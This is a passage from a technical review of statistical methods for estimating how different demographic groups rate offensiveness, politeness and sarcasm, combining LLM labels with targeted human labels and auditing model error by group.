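Variance-UCB guarantees a limit on how much precision the researcher loses by not knowing the spreads. With T labels, the loss shrinks roughly as (log T)/T when the aim is the smallest sum of variances, but only as the square root of (log T)/T when the aim is to help the worst-off group. The rates differ because a small departure from the best division barely changes the sum, since one group's loss is partly offset by another's gain, while nothing offsets a loss to the worst-off group. In the two-group example, the equal-precision division gives a sum 7% above the minimum, and the division that minimizes the sum leaves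 the worst-off group with a variance 18% higher than it needs to be.

The guarantee is weak for a budget of 200. With the spreads in the example and normally distributed data, the leading term of the bound allows the worst-off group's variance to be about 77% above the best possible. The algorithm may do much better than its bound.

Another option is to estimate the spreads from the model itself. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) do this in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, where they estimate the average quality of a system's output from a few human ratings and many automatic ones. They sort the items into strata in advance, collect a fixed number of human ratings in each, and choose a separate λ for each stratum. Because they want one overall mean, the best division gives each stratum human ratings in proportion to its size times its residual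 spread. They estimate that spread from the automatic rater's stated confidence in each label, so they need no human labels to plan the division. Poor confidence scores make the division less efficient, but the intervals remain valid in large samples.

One test of stratified PPI was to estimate how often machine-written summaries were fully supported by their source documents. With 300 human ratings, the method was about as precise as using 600 human ratings without a model. Part of the gain came from the strata and part from how the ratings were divided among them. The division mattered most in a dataset of galaxy images, where it narrowed the interval by a further ten percentage points. It helped less in the two language datasets.

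These strata were ranges of the automatic rater's own scores, not groups of people. A confidence score describes a text rather than its readers, so a researcher who divides labels among groups of annotators still has to estimate each group's spread from human labels.

### Squared error or its square root

Mehrotra and colleagues write PDI's rule as π ∝ err, where err is the predicted squared error. They cite Zrnic and Candès and Gligorić and colleagues as motivation, but both of those papers take the square root of this error. The documentation of glide-py, a software package that selects items for human labelling, also defines its uncertainty score as a root mean squared error.

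The difference matters most when the groups' errors are far apart. In the two-group example with a burn-in and smoothing, the small group would receive about 34 labels without the root and 26 with it.

The missing root could be a notation error. Only the released code can show which rule the experiments used, but the published results contain a clue. In an additional test on sarcasm ratings, the model label disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black annotators and 29% of all labels. Of 200 labels, uniform sampling drew an average of 22.9 from Black annotators, and PDI drew 31.7. If the error rates were known exactly and the burn-in and smoothing were the same, the printed rule would draw about 26 and the square-root rule about 24.

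Since PDI drew more than either, the error predictor must have exaggerated the gap. It would have had to predict about twice as much squared error for Black annotators as for the others if the code omits the root, and more than four times as much if the code includes it. The true ratio was about 1.4. The smaller exaggeration is more plausible, so the code probably follows the printed formula, which has no root. This evidence is indirect, though, and the predictor was trained on very few labels.

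If so, PDI departs from the rule that is best for the overall mean. This may not be a fault, because PDI has a different aim. In the example, omitting the root moves the division closer to what either group-level aim requires. But Mehrotra and colleagues do not derive the printed rule from such an aim, and Zrnic and Candès's optimality result does not apply to the rule.

### Bias and disagreement

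In the two-group example, squared error was the same as residual variance because the model had no average bias. Usually the two differ. For a model that gives each text one label, let m be the average rating that a group would give a particular text. The group's average squared error then has three parts:

E[(H − f)²] = b² + Var(m − f) + E[(H − m)²]

Here b is the model's average bias, the gap between the group mean and the average model label. The middle term measures how much the model's error varies from text to text, for example when it underrates insults about age but overrates swearing. The last term measures how much members of the group disagree about the same text.

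The correction removes the average bias. The residual variance (with λ = 1) consists of uneven errors and disagreement, which determine how many labels a precise estimate takes. A better model could reduce the uneven errors, but a model that gives one label per text cannot reduce the disagreement, because one label cannot match people who differ.

Suppose two groups of equal size each have an average squared error of 1.0 on a five-point scale. For the first group, the model is 0.8 points too low on average, which accounts for 0.64 of the squared error and leaves a residual variance of 0.36. For the second, the model is right on average, but the group's members disagree with one another, and the residual variance is 1.0. A rule based on squared error would give both groups the same number of labels. With 25 labels each, the standard error of the mean rating is 0.12 for the first group and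 0.20 for the second. Making the standard errors equal would require moving about 12 labels from the first group to the second.

This is awkward for a method meant to help groups the model represents badly. A researcher who only wants precise estimates should ask the divided group more often, whatever the average bias, while one who wants to hear from people whose views the model gets wrong should ask the misjudged group, however much its members disagree. A rule based on squared error adds bias and disagreement together, so it serves neither aim fully.

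Fisch and colleagues simulated the effects of bias and noise separately, using two strata of equal size. When the automatic rater's average bias differed between the strata, correcting each stratum on its own made the estimate much more precise, and under their formula there was no reason to shift labels from one to the other. When the rater was noisier in one stratum, shifting labels to that stratum improved precision further.

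Zrnic and Candès had a good reason to use squared error, because a constant bias adds to the variance of their estimate when the number of labels varies. That bias drops out when the number of labels in each stratum is fixed, as in Fisch and colleagues' method, and when PDI takes weighted averages. Residual variance would therefore suit PDI's estimator better.

The tuning weight λ widens the gap between the model's squared error and the residual variance. With the best λ and many model labels, the residual variance is Var(H) · (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between model labels and human ratings in the group. It cannot exceed the variance of the ratings, because the best λ is zero when the model labels are uncorrelated with them, and the estimate then ignores the model. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1, and the model labels are unrelated to them and two points too low on average.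 The squared error is then at least 5, but the group needs no more human labels than it would without a model.

A researcher could remove most of the bias from the sampling rule by subtracting each group's average residual before squaring, but that average would also be uncertain for a small group with about five ratings in the burn-in. Separating uneven errors from disagreement is even harder, because several members of the group would have to rate the same text. Splitting varied groups into more homogeneous ones, as Mehrotra and colleagues suggest, would make each group smaller, and they note that it takes knowledge of the subject and some experimentation.

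### People who belong to several groups

All the divisions above assume that each annotator belongs to exactly one group. But an older Black woman, for example, belongs to groups defined by age, race and gender, and her rating counts towards the mean of each. A researcher therefore cannot set the number of labels for each group independently, because each label adds to the total of every group its annotator belongs to.

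A method can also collect more labels from some groups and fewer from others. In the offensiveness test by Mehrotra and colleagues, PDI collected more labels on average than uniform sampling from people aged 50 or older (25.8 against 21.6) and from women (152.3 against 143.7), but fewer from Black annotators (6.8 against 9.0). These totals do not show whether PDI asked older Black women more or less often than uniform sampling did.

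Separate estimates for age, race and gender also don't show how well the model represents people with a particular combination of these traits. Its labels might be about right on average for women and for Black annotators, yet be far from the views of older Black women. The boosted trees would need examples from that group to detect the error. If the three traits were unrelated in this dataset, older Black women would supply between three and four of the 1,000 ratings, and about 70% of burn-ins would include none of them.

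Treating every combination of demographic traits as its own group soon exhausts the budget. Two genders, three age groups, three racial groups and three levels of education make 54 combinations, so a budget of 200 labels allows fewer than four for each. Mehrotra and colleagues leave joint groups to future work and expect them to need larger budgets. Joint groups would also need more annotators. With a residual spread of 1.2 points, estimating the ratings of older Black women to within ±0.5 would take about 22 ratings, roughly six times as many as the offensiveness data probably contain.

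## Audits: whether model error differs between groups

Adaptive sampling by group can beat uniform sampling only if the model's error depends on the annotator's group, and only if the error predictor can detect the difference from a few labels. A uniform sample of human labels will correct an error that is the same for every group, however large it is. An auditor therefore has to measure both the size of the error and how much it differs between groups.

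### The POPQUORN ratings

Most of the evidence comes from POPQUORN, the dataset that contains the Reddit comment about women's studies. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected its 45,000 labels from 1,484 annotators, who were meant to represent the US population and were paid $12 an hour. In two of the four tasks, annotators rated text from 1 to 5. 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments are, and 506 people gave 25,042 ratings of how polite 3,718 emails from the energy company Enron are. The other two tasks are answering questions and rewriting text to make it more polite.

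Each person rated about 50 texts, so the dataset contains far fewer people than ratings. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), only 65 of the 262 offensiveness annotators belonged to racial or ethnic minorities.

### Eight models without human correction

Mehrotra and colleagues drew 1,000 ratings from each of the two rating tasks and had eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the same texts. They prompted each model in three ways: with the instructions alone, with ten rated examples added, and with a persona added. They then estimated group means from the model labels alone. Coverage here appears to be the share of 11 groups, defined by gender, race, age or education, whose 95% interval contained the human mean.

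The intervals were narrow but in the wrong place, and the highest coverage for any model and prompt was 0.73, or 8 of 11 groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this on politeness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B reached it on offensiveness, all with rated examples in the prompt. Median coverage was 0.45 for politeness and 0.09 for offensiveness.

Much of this error had little to do with groups. With the instructions alone, Mistral Large 3 missed the human figures for offensiveness by 67 percentage points on average, so it must have been badly wrong about nearly everyone. Ten rated examples halved that error and cut Claude Haiku 4.5's from 29 points to 5. The main problem seems to have been where the models placed the line between a 1 and a 2, and examples can show them where people draw it.

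GPT-5.2's results by age are better evidence of a gap between groups. The table gives estimation error in percentage points, with coverage over 20 trials in brackets.

| Task | Prompt | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Instructions alone | 4.1 (95%) | 6.9 (80%) | 11.5 (90%) |
| Politeness | With examples | 2.5 (100%) | 3.8 (100%) | 16.3 (75%) |
| Politeness | With persona | 3.6 (100%) | 4.6 (95%) | 12.9 (85%) |
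| Offensiveness | Instructions alone | 14.1 (15%) | 18.4 (5%) | 27.9 (15%) |
| Offensiveness | With examples | 8.0 (65%) | 10.1 (60%) | 24.5 (35%) |
| Offensiveness | With persona | 13.1 (25%) | 17.5 (0%) | 28.4 (15%) |

Coverage is higher here than in the eight-model comparison, probably because each trial used fewer labels and so produced wider intervals.

On offensiveness, the error for people aged 50 or older was two to three times the error for those under 35. The gap on politeness is less certain, because older people gave so few of those ratings that chance alone could produce a large error. The examples may also have contributed to that gap. They reduced the error for both younger groups but raised it for the oldest, and most of them must have come from younger annotators, since the researchers chose them at random.

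PDI depends on this kind of gap, and it did send more labels to the oldest group. But the significance tests that Mehrotra and colleagues report for POPQUORN are for differences in the human ratings, not in the model's error.

### Race, education and gender

A larger audit found gaps along other lines. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on POPQUORN's two rating tasks and on ratings of how intimate tweets are. They compared the probabilities that a model assigns to the five possible ratings with the ratings that a group actually gave, using the score

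s = 1 − EMD/4

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for opposite extremes. It can detect differences that don't show up in the mean. In one example, four men all gave middling ratings while four women split between the low and high ends, but both groups had the same average.

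Without any information about the annotator, the models best matched White and college-educated annotators. Among instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests), the average gap in scores between White and Black annotators was 0.047, comparable to moving almost a fifth of the ratings by one point. The score can understate the match for groups with few annotators per text. When the researchers equalised those numbers, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models. The gap between men and women was below 0.01. Most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators, in line with GPT-5.2's errors on older ones.

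According to Occhipinti and colleagues, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), an earlier audit of two commercial models on POPQUORN, also found the models furthest from Black annotators and found no effect of gender. The evidence of group differences is weaker outside offensive language. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgements about what is reasonable, found that strong alignment with a demographic group on any one question was relatively rare, although a subtle pattern appeared across all the questions.

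### Persona prompting

A model that leans towards one group's view can be told whose view to take, but this did not reliably reduce error in the eight models that Mehrotra and colleagues tested. Their persona prompts told the model that it was a person of a certain gender, age and education and that it should answer from that person's perspective. The results are compared here with those from the instructions alone, since neither prompt contains examples. On offensiveness, the persona increased the error of six models, from 29 to 48 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 46 to 64 for Llama 3 8B. On politeness, it reduced the error of four models and increased that of the other four. The persona made GPT-5.2 slightly worse for people aged 50 or older on both tasks.

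Occhipinti and colleagues found that personas had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned models, but this average combined gains for White annotators and men with losses for Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women.

The personas changed the models' ratings, but often by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators in general, and the matching persona raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were 0.003 above average, yet the matching persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails slightly less polite than average, but the persona made the models rate them more polite. Personas tended to bring the models' politeness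 ratings closer to the annotators', but mainly because the models had rated emails too low for everyone and the personas raised those ratings.

Survey research gives similar results. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that personas gave no consistent overall gain on World Values Survey questions, and that the largest shifts were in a few questions and small subgroups. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that personas work better where people's judgements are fairly consistent. If so, personas are less useful for tasks where judgements vary widely, which is where group differences matter most.

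### Irony, sarcasm and hate speech

Mehrotra and colleagues also looked for gaps in three datasets outside POPQUORN. MultiPICo contains judgements of whether replies on Reddit and Twitter are ironic. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC) contains ratings of how sarcastic a response is, which the researchers reduced to yes or no. HS-Brexit contains judgements of whether tweets about Brexit are hate speech. They sampled 1,000 labels from each, had GPT-OSS-120B label the same texts with the three kinds of prompt, and tested whether the model's error rate depended on the annotator's group.

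| Dataset | Annotator groups compared | Model error rate, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Gender, age, ethnicity, nationality | 25–39% |
| CSC | Gender, age, ethnicity | 23–39% |
| HS-Brexit | Muslim immigrants in the UK, other annotators | 15–23% |

The researchers count 21 tests, although eight ways of grouping annotators and three prompts make 24. None showed a significant difference after Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The smallest p-value was 0.031, and the corrected threshold is about 0.002 for either count.

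The lack of a difference in model error is unsurprising for irony, because the human labels did not differ significantly between groups either. If a model gives each text one label and two groups would rate the same texts alike, the model's error must be the same for both groups.

A non-significant result doesn't show that error is equal across groups. On CSC with rated examples, the error rate was 38% for Black evaluators, who gave only 117 of the labels, and 23% to 30% for the other ethnic groups. If the true gap between Black evaluators and everyone else were ten points, a direct comparison with this many labels would pass the corrected threshold only about a fifth of the time. An uncorrected comparison of the observed rates would give a p-value of about 0.02, but that is weak evidence because the gap was chosen after seeing the data.

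### Equal error with unequal ratings

In HS-Brexit, one group of annotators called 5% of the tweets hateful and the other 21%, a highly significant difference, yet the model's error rate was about the same for both. This is possible because an error rate counts false alarms and misses equally. The table shows how it could happen with 100 tweets, using the two real human rates and invented numbers for the rest.

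| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful according to the group | 5 | 21 |
| Hateful according to the model | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful according to both | 3 | 11 |
| False alarms (model only) | 13 | 5 |
| Misses (group only) | 2 | 10 |
| Total errors | 15 | 15 |

The model is wrong about 15 tweets for each group, but it overstates the first group's rate of 5% by 11 points and understates the second group's rate of 21% by 5. Some such bias is unavoidable when the model gives each tweet one label, because any single rate is at least 8 points away from one of the groups' rates. A test for equal error can therefore find no difference between the groups even when the model misrepresents the average view of at least one of them.

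Human labels would correct both biases, but the two groups can need different numbers of labels even when the model's error is equal. In the example, the residual variance with the best tuning weight λ is about 0.04 for the first group and 0.12 for the second, so estimating both rates equally precisely would take almost three times as many labels from the second group. PDI would not assign those extra labels, because it uses only squared error. The test that Mehrotra and colleagues ran therefore shows whether PDI would move labels between groups, but not necessarily whether moving them would help.

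HS-Brexit also provides only weak evidence about groups. Only six people labelled the tweets, three in each group, so a difference between the groups could be due to the individuals in them.

### Models that estimate a group's average

Models that are poor at playing a member of a group can still be good at estimating what the group thinks. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They took the true percentages for 120 comments from direct ratings by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people per comment. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single estimate from a person, even one who belonged to the group. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

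The result sounds as if it makes human labels unnecessary, but three to five ratings are a low standard. Suppose a share p of the group finds a comment toxic. The average of k members' yes-or-no ratings has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, so a model with bias μ and variance V is more accurate if

μ² + V < p(1 − p)/k

When a comment divides the group evenly, the average of four ratings has a variance of 0.0625, or a typical error of 25 percentage points. A model's estimate could be off by almost that much and still be more accurate than the four ratings. Averaging over a thousand comments largely cancels the chance errors in people's ratings but leaves any consistent bias in the model's estimates. The finding is therefore compatible with the poor coverage on POPQUORN, where the task was to estimate an average over many texts.

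The models' accuracy also varied by group. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, all 16 models were less accurate for college-educated women than for college-educated people overall, and less accurate still for college-educated Black and Latina women. But several were more accurate for Generation Z men without a college education than for Generation Z as a whole, so models are not reliably less accurate for narrower groups.

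Amin and colleagues then tested how well the models estimated differences between groups. For each comment, they compared the estimated difference between two groups with the real one. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human estimators who belonged to the group in question, but between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every group can have a low average error and still be wrong wherever the groups differ.

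For example, one comment insulted all men. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. The true figure was 89%.

### How much demographics explain

The error predictor misses errors that depend on individual temperament rather than demographics. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

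Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, re-analysed the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. They first used a statistical model that allowed some comments to be more offensive than others but treated ratings by the same person as independent, and found significant effects of race, age and education. When they also allowed some annotators to be generally stricter than others, none of these effects remained significant.

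The estimated effects hardly changed. Black annotators rated comments about 0.18 points higher than the reference group in the first analysis and 0.19 in the second, but the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Judging by the larger standard error, the 13,036 ratings contain about as much information on this difference as 1,000 independent ones. The differences may well be real, but 262 people are too few to establish them.

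Groups may also differ only on certain texts. In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues found no effect of age on its own, but the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. PDI's error predictor would not detect such a pattern.

### Testing for a gap with the burn-in

The evidence that model error differs between groups is strongest for judgements of offensiveness, between racial groups in many models and between age groups in GPT-5.2. The evidence is weak for gender and for irony. These audits tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models may have different gaps. Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models matched annotators better overall but were no better at adopting a stated group's view. Researchers therefore need to test the model and task they plan to use.

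Mehrotra and colleagues suggest using the burn-in to check whether model error differs between groups, since it already supplies human ratings to compare with the model labels. The researcher would average the squared error within each group and compare the averages. However, a small burn-in can reliably reveal only large gaps. If it consisted of 100 labels from the sarcasm data, about 12 would come from Black evaluators, and the standard error of the gap in error rates would be about 14 percentage points. A true gap would have to be about 40 points for the researcher to detect it four times out of five. Detecting a ten-point gap that often would take nearly 1,600 labels, eight times the budget of 200.

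A researcher is more likely to detect a gap by naming one comparison in advance, which avoids the correction for multiple tests. Taking half of the burn-in from the small group would also lower the detectable gap from about 40 points to 25, but the burn-in would no longer be uniform and its labels would need weights. If some annotators supply several ratings, the researcher should average each person's errors first and compare people rather than ratings.

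Even a clear gap in error could reflect disagreement within the group, so the researcher also needs a second human opinion on the same texts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, had two additional annotators label a small sample and used their error rate to estimate how much of the model's error came from the difficulty of the task. If the people are wrong on 20% of texts and the model on 30%, the method attributes 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, of the model's errors to task difficulty. This is a rough rule, since it would still attribute half of the errors to the model itself if the model were wrong exactly as often as people. It also requires a correct answer for each text, which subjective tasks don't have. For those tasks, a researcher could instead compare how far the model's labels are from a group member's with how far two group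 members' labels are from each other.

Before buying any human labels, a researcher studying offensiveness can run the chosen model on all 1,500 POPQUORN comments and use the existing ratings to compare its errors across the 262 annotators, paying only for the model's labels. The result may not carry over to other texts or people. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of another dataset into two random halves, only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. But a gap that appears in both the existing ratings and the burn-in is a much better reason to use adaptive sampling than a gap in a burn-in of 100 labels alone.

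## Replays of existing ratings: what the targeted groups gained and others lost

Where a model's error differs between groups, adaptive sampling should make the estimates for the worst-represented groups more precise. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this by replaying ratings that people had already given. In a replay, a program hides the human ratings for a pool of text-annotator pairs. Whenever the sampling method selects a pair, the program reveals its rating and counts it as one label collected. These tests can measure how the choice of labels affects precision, but not how annotators react to being asked more often, because no annotator did any extra work.

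PDI drew 200 ratings from a pool of about 1,000, half in the burn-in and half in three adaptive batches. Uniform PPI, the comparison method, drew all 200 uniformly and applied the same type of correction. The researchers ran each method 20 times per task and treated the group means in the whole pool as the truth. They report errors in percentage points, apparently because they reduced each rating to yes or no, as they say they did for sarcasm.

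Two of the pools, one of politeness ratings and one of offensiveness ratings, came from POPQUORN and had model labels from GPT-5.2. The third came from the sarcasm corpus CSC and had model labels from GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers chose CSC because it had the largest gap in model error among their three additional datasets. They didn't run PDI on the irony and hate-speech data because they expected no advantage there, so the replays cover tasks where the method had a reasonable chance of helping.

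### Results by group

The table gives the average number of labels per trial, the estimation error in percentage points and the coverage. "Uniform" stands for uniform PPI.

| Task | Group | Labels, uniform | Labels, PDI | Error, uniform | Error, PDI | Coverage, uniform | Coverage, PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Age 18–34 | 106.8 | 105.0 | 2.93 | 5.51 | 100% | 90% |
| Politeness | Age 35–49 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 2.49 | 4.58 | 100% | 95% |
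| Politeness | Age 50+ | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.63 | 11.23 | 85% | 95% |
| Politeness | Average | | | 6.35 | 7.10 | 95% | 93% |
| Offensiveness | Age 18–34 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 2.38 | 7.31 | 100% | 95% |
| Offensiveness | Age 35–49 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 3.57 | 5.57 | 95% | 95% |
| Offensiveness | Age 50+ | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.64 | 5.24 | 90% | 95% |
| Offensiveness | Average | | | 3.86 | 6.04 | 95% | 95% |
| Sarcasm | White | 149.9 | 141.5 | 2.62 | 3.14 | 90% | 100% |
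| Sarcasm | Black | 22.9 | 31.7 | 8.67 | 8.21 | 95% | 100% |
| Sarcasm | Asian | 13.9 | 13.0 | 8.82 | 12.44 | 85% | 95% |
| Sarcasm | Mixed ethnicity | 9.1 | 8.3 | 14.25 | 14.26 | 75% | 95% |
| Sarcasm | Average | | | 8.59 | 9.51 | 86% | 98% |

PDI took extra labels from the groups for which the model's labels were least accurate, which were people aged 50 or older on the first two tasks and Black annotators on sarcasm. The estimation error for these groups fell by 18%, 7% and 5%. If n of a group's N ratings are sampled at random, the typical error is proportional to √(1/n − 1/N). By this formula, the extra labels alone should have reduced the errors by about 17%, 11% and 19%. The fall for politeness was close to the predicted one, but the fall for sarcasm was much smaller than predicted.

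Error rose for every other group, though by only 0.01 points for annotators of mixed ethnicity. The average error across groups rose on all three tasks, so Mehrotra and colleagues describe PDI as a way to improve estimates for particular groups, not as a generally better alternative to uniform PPI. The simple averages understate the losses on politeness because they give about 46 ratings from older people the same weight as about 534 from people under 35. When each group is weighted by its number of ratings, the average error rose from 3.2 to 5.4 points on politeness, from 3.3 to 6.3 on offensiveness and from 4.3 to 4.9 on sarcasm.

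PDI also offers little advantage to a researcher who cares most about the least precise estimate. It reduced the largest error on politeness, but on offensiveness the largest error rose from 5.64 points under uniform PPI, for the oldest group, to 7.31 under PDI, for the youngest. On sarcasm, uniform sampling drew so few labels from Asian annotators and annotators of mixed ethnicity that the estimates for these groups were already less precise than the one for Black annotators. PDI drew even fewer labels from them because it allocates labels according to the model's error, not the precision of the estimate.

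PDI did better on coverage. Across the ten groups in the table, its intervals contained the pool mean in 191 of 200 cases, compared with 183 for uniform PPI. Most of the difference came from the sarcasm replay. For Asian annotators, coverage rose from 85% to 95% even though estimation error grew by 3.6 points, so the gain probably came from wider intervals rather than more accurate estimates. Wider intervals can still be an improvement, because uniform PPI's intervals seem to have been too narrow for the smallest groups. But the researchers evaluated coverage and estimation error, not interval width, so a reader can't tell how much less useful the extra width made the intervals.

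For two of the three targeted groups, one version of the uncorrected model labels was about as accurate as PDI. For the politeness ratings of people aged 50 or older, GPT-5.2 with instructions alone was off by 11.46 points and PDI by 11.23. For Black annotators' sarcasm ratings, GPT-OSS-120B with instructions alone was off by 8.64 points and PDI by 8.21. This fits the finding by Amin and colleagues that a model can match the average of a few human ratings, although they also say people remain indispensable for rare and underrepresented populations.

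However, a researcher would have needed luck to choose those prompts. The uncorrected error for Black annotators on sarcasm was 20.22 points when the prompt included rated examples, and no prompt brought the oldest group's error on offensiveness close to its error under PDI. Human labels protect against a bad model or prompt, and uniform PPI does this as well as PDI.

### Why error rose where label counts barely changed

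On politeness, people aged 18–34 supplied 1.8 fewer labels under PDI, out of about 107. Losing those labels should have raised the group's error by about 1%, from 2.93 to 2.96 points, but the error rose to 5.51. On offensiveness, the same group supplied 1.9 fewer labels and its error tripled.

Unequal weights are the most obvious explanation. The error predictor uses other traits besides age, so two people aged 25 can have different chances of selection. On politeness, PDI drew 9.6 more labels from people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma than uniform sampling did, and 11.0 fewer from people with a college degree. Labels from people who were less likely to be selected get larger weights, and an average in which a few labels count heavily is less precise than a plain average of the same number of labels.

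A standard approximation measures the loss by the number of equally weighted labels that would carry the same information, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each label. For example, if 50 labels have a weight of 1 and two that were unlikely to be selected have a weight of 10, the weights add up to 70 and their squares to 250. The 52 labels then carry about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones.

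The sarcasm replay supports this explanation. PDI drew more labels from women than uniform sampling did (110.8 against 105.2) and more from people aged 35–49 (75.2 against 69.8). Mehrotra and colleagues report that uniform PPI still had the lower estimation error in every gender and age group. They consider this normal when the model's error is nearly the same for everyone, and expect the weights in such cases to add variance without any benefit.

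But unequal weights should not have done this much damage, at least if each weight reflects a pair's overall chance of selection, π. Every pair has a 0.10 chance of being in the burn-in, and smoothing adds at least 0.01 in the adaptive half, so π is never below about 0.11, compared with 0.20 under uniform sampling. A pair's contribution to the variance is proportional to (1 − π)/π, which is 4 when π is 0.20 and about 8.1 when it is 0.11. Even if every pair that mattered had that minimum chance, the variance would only double, and the typical error would rise by about 42%.

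For people aged 18–34, that limit is 4.2 points on politeness and 3.4 on offensiveness, but the reported errors were 5.51 and 7.31. The errors for people aged 35–49 also exceeded their limits, though by less.

One possible cause is that the experiments based each label's weight on its probability of selection in the round that selected it, instead of its overall probability. The burn-in would then no longer limit the weights, and a label drawn at a tenth of the uniform probability would count ten times as much as an ordinary label from the same round. Mehrotra and colleagues define π only as the annotation probability, which could mean either. If this is the cause, calculating the weights differently could remove much of the loss without changing whom the researcher asks. The tuning weight λ may also have contributed, because PDI estimates it from the same unequally weighted labels. Chance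 could also explain part of the increase.

### Who received the extra labels

PDI's label totals understate how strongly it favoured the targeted groups, because they include the burn-in. On politeness, uniform sampling drew an average of 9.2 labels from people aged 50 or older, so about 4.6 of those would fall in the burn-in, the first hundred labels. PDI drew 12.2 in total, which leaves about 7.6 for the adaptive half. That is about 65% more than uniform sampling would have drawn in the same half, although the total was only 33% higher. The same calculation gives increases of about 39% for the oldest group on offensiveness and about 77% for Black annotators on sarcasm.

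The number of labels from people aged 50 or older would rise more in a larger study. With a budget of 1,000 labels, a burn-in of 100 and the same preference in the adaptive rounds, they would supply 59% more labels than under uniform sampling, if the researcher could find enough of them.

The next table compares the labels drawn from each group by uniform sampling and by PDI. A dash means the published results include no figure for that group and task.

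| Group | Politeness, uniform → PDI | Offensiveness, uniform → PDI | Sarcasm, uniform → PDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 85.1 → 78.7 | 143.7 → 152.3 | 105.2 → 110.8 |
| Men | 114.9 → 121.3 | 56.4 → 47.6 | 94.8 → 89.2 |
| White | 140.2 → 135.8 | 162.9 → 164.7 | 149.9 → 141.5 |
| Black | 28.8 → 34.3 | 9.0 → 6.8 | 22.9 → 31.7 |
| Asian | – | 20.2 → 17.4 | 13.9 → 13.0 |
| Hispanic | 31.1 → 29.9 | – | – |
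| Age 50+ | 9.2 → 12.2 | 21.6 → 25.8 | 33.5 → 29.2 |
| High-school diploma | 63.6 → 73.2 | 68.5 → 67.5 | – |
| College degree | 94.8 → 83.8 | 103.2 → 102.4 | – |
| Graduate degree | 31.9 → 32.8 | 11.4 → 12.2 | – |

No group outside the majority gained labels on all three tasks. Black annotators supplied 19% more labels on politeness and 38% more on sarcasm, but 24% fewer on offensiveness. People aged 50 or older supplied more on the two POPQUORN tasks but 13% fewer on sarcasm, where the model's error rate was lowest for them. Women supplied fewer labels on politeness and more on the other two tasks.

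Some of this variation is expected from a method that responds to error. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* found that three models agreed more often with White annotators on both POPQUORN tasks, but more often with non-white annotators on a different set of toxicity ratings. The differences were small, and the study concluded that models have no general tendency to agree more with one demographic group. Researchers therefore can't assume that the groups a method sampled heavily on one task will be the right ones to sample on the next.

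The drop for Black annotators on offensiveness is harder to justify. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, the models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. If GPT-5.2 has a similar pattern, PDI moved labels in the wrong direction on the task where the gap was larger.

A likely reason is that the error predictor didn't know the annotators' race. Mehrotra and colleagues list only gender, age and education as features for the POPQUORN tests, so any change in the labels by race could be a side effect of those traits. For example, PDI drew 16% fewer offensiveness labels from men, so Black annotators would have lost labels if the few in that pool were mostly men. The model may also have represented these annotators well. The published estimation errors for POPQUORN are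 by age, so the effect on estimates by race is unknown.

PDI also moved more labels by education and gender than by age. On politeness, people with a high-school diploma gained 9.6 labels, while the oldest group gained 3.0. On offensiveness, about nine labels moved from men to women, twice as many as the oldest group gained. The older annotators' extra labels were not aimed at the texts they rated differently from others. Mehrotra and colleagues found that people aged 50 or older tended to rate emails differently when these asked for information, expressed hope or ended with a polite closing, but the error predictor cannot distinguish such emails from others.

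### What twenty trials can establish

Each reported error is an average over 20 random draws, and another 20 draws would give a different average. If an estimate is normally distributed around the true value, the average of 20 absolute errors has a standard error of about 17% of that average. This gives a rough test of the reported changes if the trials of the two methods are treated as independent.

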